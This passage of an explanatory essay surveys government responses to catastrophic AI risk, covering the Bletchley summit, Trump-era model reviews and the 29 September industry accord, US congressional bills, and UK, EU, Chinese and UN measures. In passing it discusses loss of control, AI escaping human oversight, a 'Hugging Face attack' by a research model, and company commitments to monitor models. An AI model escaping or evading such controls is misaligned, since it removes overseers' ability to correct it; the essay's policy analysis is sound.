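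MIRI's researchers reply that attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defence, as it may with engineered diseases. Even where defence would win eventually, attackers may get the new tools first. This argument is persuasive for a sudden, very capable enemy, but it isn't a reason to reject better disease surveillance or safer software, which a country could pursue alongside a halt. Resilience offers less protection against a gradual loss of control, because it depends on people still being in charge while they adapt.

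### The summit at Bletchley Park

Governments first discussed these dangers together at Britain's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration mentioned problems of control but not extinction, and it set no limits on AI development.

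Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had gone further in a speech a week earlier. He repeated the experts' statement on extinction and said that in the most extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely, though he thought this unlikely. He added that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because he didn't think a government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet understand. Instead he set up what became the UK's AI Security Institute. A reliable way to inspect data centres might do more than another warning to persuade someone like Sunak, who already accepts that the danger is real, that a law would help.

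Later summits moved away from the subject. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made voluntary safety promises. At the 2025 summit in Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

### A White House that doubts the danger

President Trump's objection is more basic than Sunak's, because he denies that the predicted harms will happen. If he is right, better inspections and fairer treaties are unnecessary. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said that "a lot of negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". AFP's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026) and Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), for NPR, both report the remark.

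Yet Trump's administration, which began by removing rules, had already restricted AI companies more forcefully than many supporters of regulation expected. Three days after returning to office, Trump revoked an order that had required AI companies to share their safety tests, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. In December 2025 he told officials to act against state AI laws.

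The policy changed when models became good at hacking. In mid-June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), officials feared that foreign adversaries might use Anthropic's model to attack American companies and infrastructure. By the end of June OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and each needed an official's approval.

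Trump signed an order on 2 June that led to a voluntary review of new models. Companies could give the government and selected partners access for up to 30 days before release. Secret tests of hacking ability would determine which models needed a review. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. Officials said the review would for now exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. More than ten companies discussed the plan at the White House on 4 August.

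The review selected models for their hacking ability, which is only part of what an AI would need to escape human control. Outsiders also couldn't judge whether the tests were any good. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose what was in the framework or when companies would start using it. They still had not published it more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

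It was also less voluntary than it sounded. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that a company could not really refuse once the White House considered its model a security risk. Five Democratic senators complained to the White House that companies needed clear public rules instead of changing orders.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump met the industry's leaders again on 29 September. Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed an accord with him. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to control and monitor their models, hire outside auditors, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports.

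Trump called the companies' accord "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time, but Trump said that day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that only regulation, legal liability and an end to the AI race would reduce the risks.

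A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the work. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that it had adopted a charter. In early December it agreed dates with the companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
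|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates make broken promises easier to notice. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies may improve their models, so a company could keep every promise in it and still build a superintelligence as quickly as it liked.

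The government's AI testers may also be losing some independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, which is meant to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This would give a president who thinks the danger is imaginary more influence over the people who look for it.

### Congress

Congress considered many AI bills but passed none of the main ones. By 17 September, eleven bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little prospect of agreement while Trump opposed regulation. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some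 states acted on their own. Florida, for example, tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

By 4 December members had put forward three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

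| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Company needs approval first | Model must meet government standards |
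| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | Regulator can set them |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" without undermining innovation. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and uniform national standards that would avoid differing state laws. Trahan's revised version dropped the aim of avoiding differing state laws, and Obernolte had not joined it by December. Obernolte evidently accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, so his disagreement with people who want a halt is mostly about what government should do.

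The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the extinction argument. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, including research models like the one in the Hugging Face attack. The regulator could also limit how quickly a company's models improved and require people to oversee its research, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models harmed outsiders without being told to.

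It was the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. Its biggest weakness is that most of its powers would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will have grown about sixfold by then.

Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety campaigners called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It was weaker than Anthropic's position in August, when the company wanted the government to be able to block risky models directly and opposed overriding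 state laws without an equally strong replacement. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Few members of Congress went as far as MIRI, but Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont did, or nearly did. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he declared AI a national emergency and called for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence.

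### Britain, Europe, China and the United Nations

In 2024 the British government that succeeded Sunak's promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians, organised by the campaign group ControlAI, were still asking for those rules. Britain's main contribution has been its AI Security Institute, which has tested the leading models and published some of the best evidence about them. The institute tests models by agreement with the companies, because no British law required companies to cooperate when it began.

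The European Union has gone further in law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the largest general-purpose models, and to report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of those risks. A model normally falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction in 2023, but the Commission has supervised frontier AI rather than tried to stop it.

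China signed the Bletchley declaration, and its official safety guidance discusses the possibility of people losing control of AI. China also makes companies register chatbots before offering them to the public, although the authorities look mainly for political and social content they want to suppress. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These steps show that Chinese officials take some of the danger seriously, but not that China would accept a halt, especially one that froze an American lead or let American inspectors into its data centres.

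At the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres supported an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors under MIRI's agreement would do a similar job with chips. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence and a regular forum for governments to discuss it. Both are much weaker than the agency Guterres supported, and neither can inspect data centres. The following month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

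During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump didn't want to go much further. "Because we're leading," he said. "Why would I want to do anything?" That makes sense if the first country to build superintelligence can control it, but if it can't, an American lead would only mean that the disaster starts in the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries start with small measures to build confidence, and the new channel could be one of them. Neither government has agreed to limit what its companies may train.
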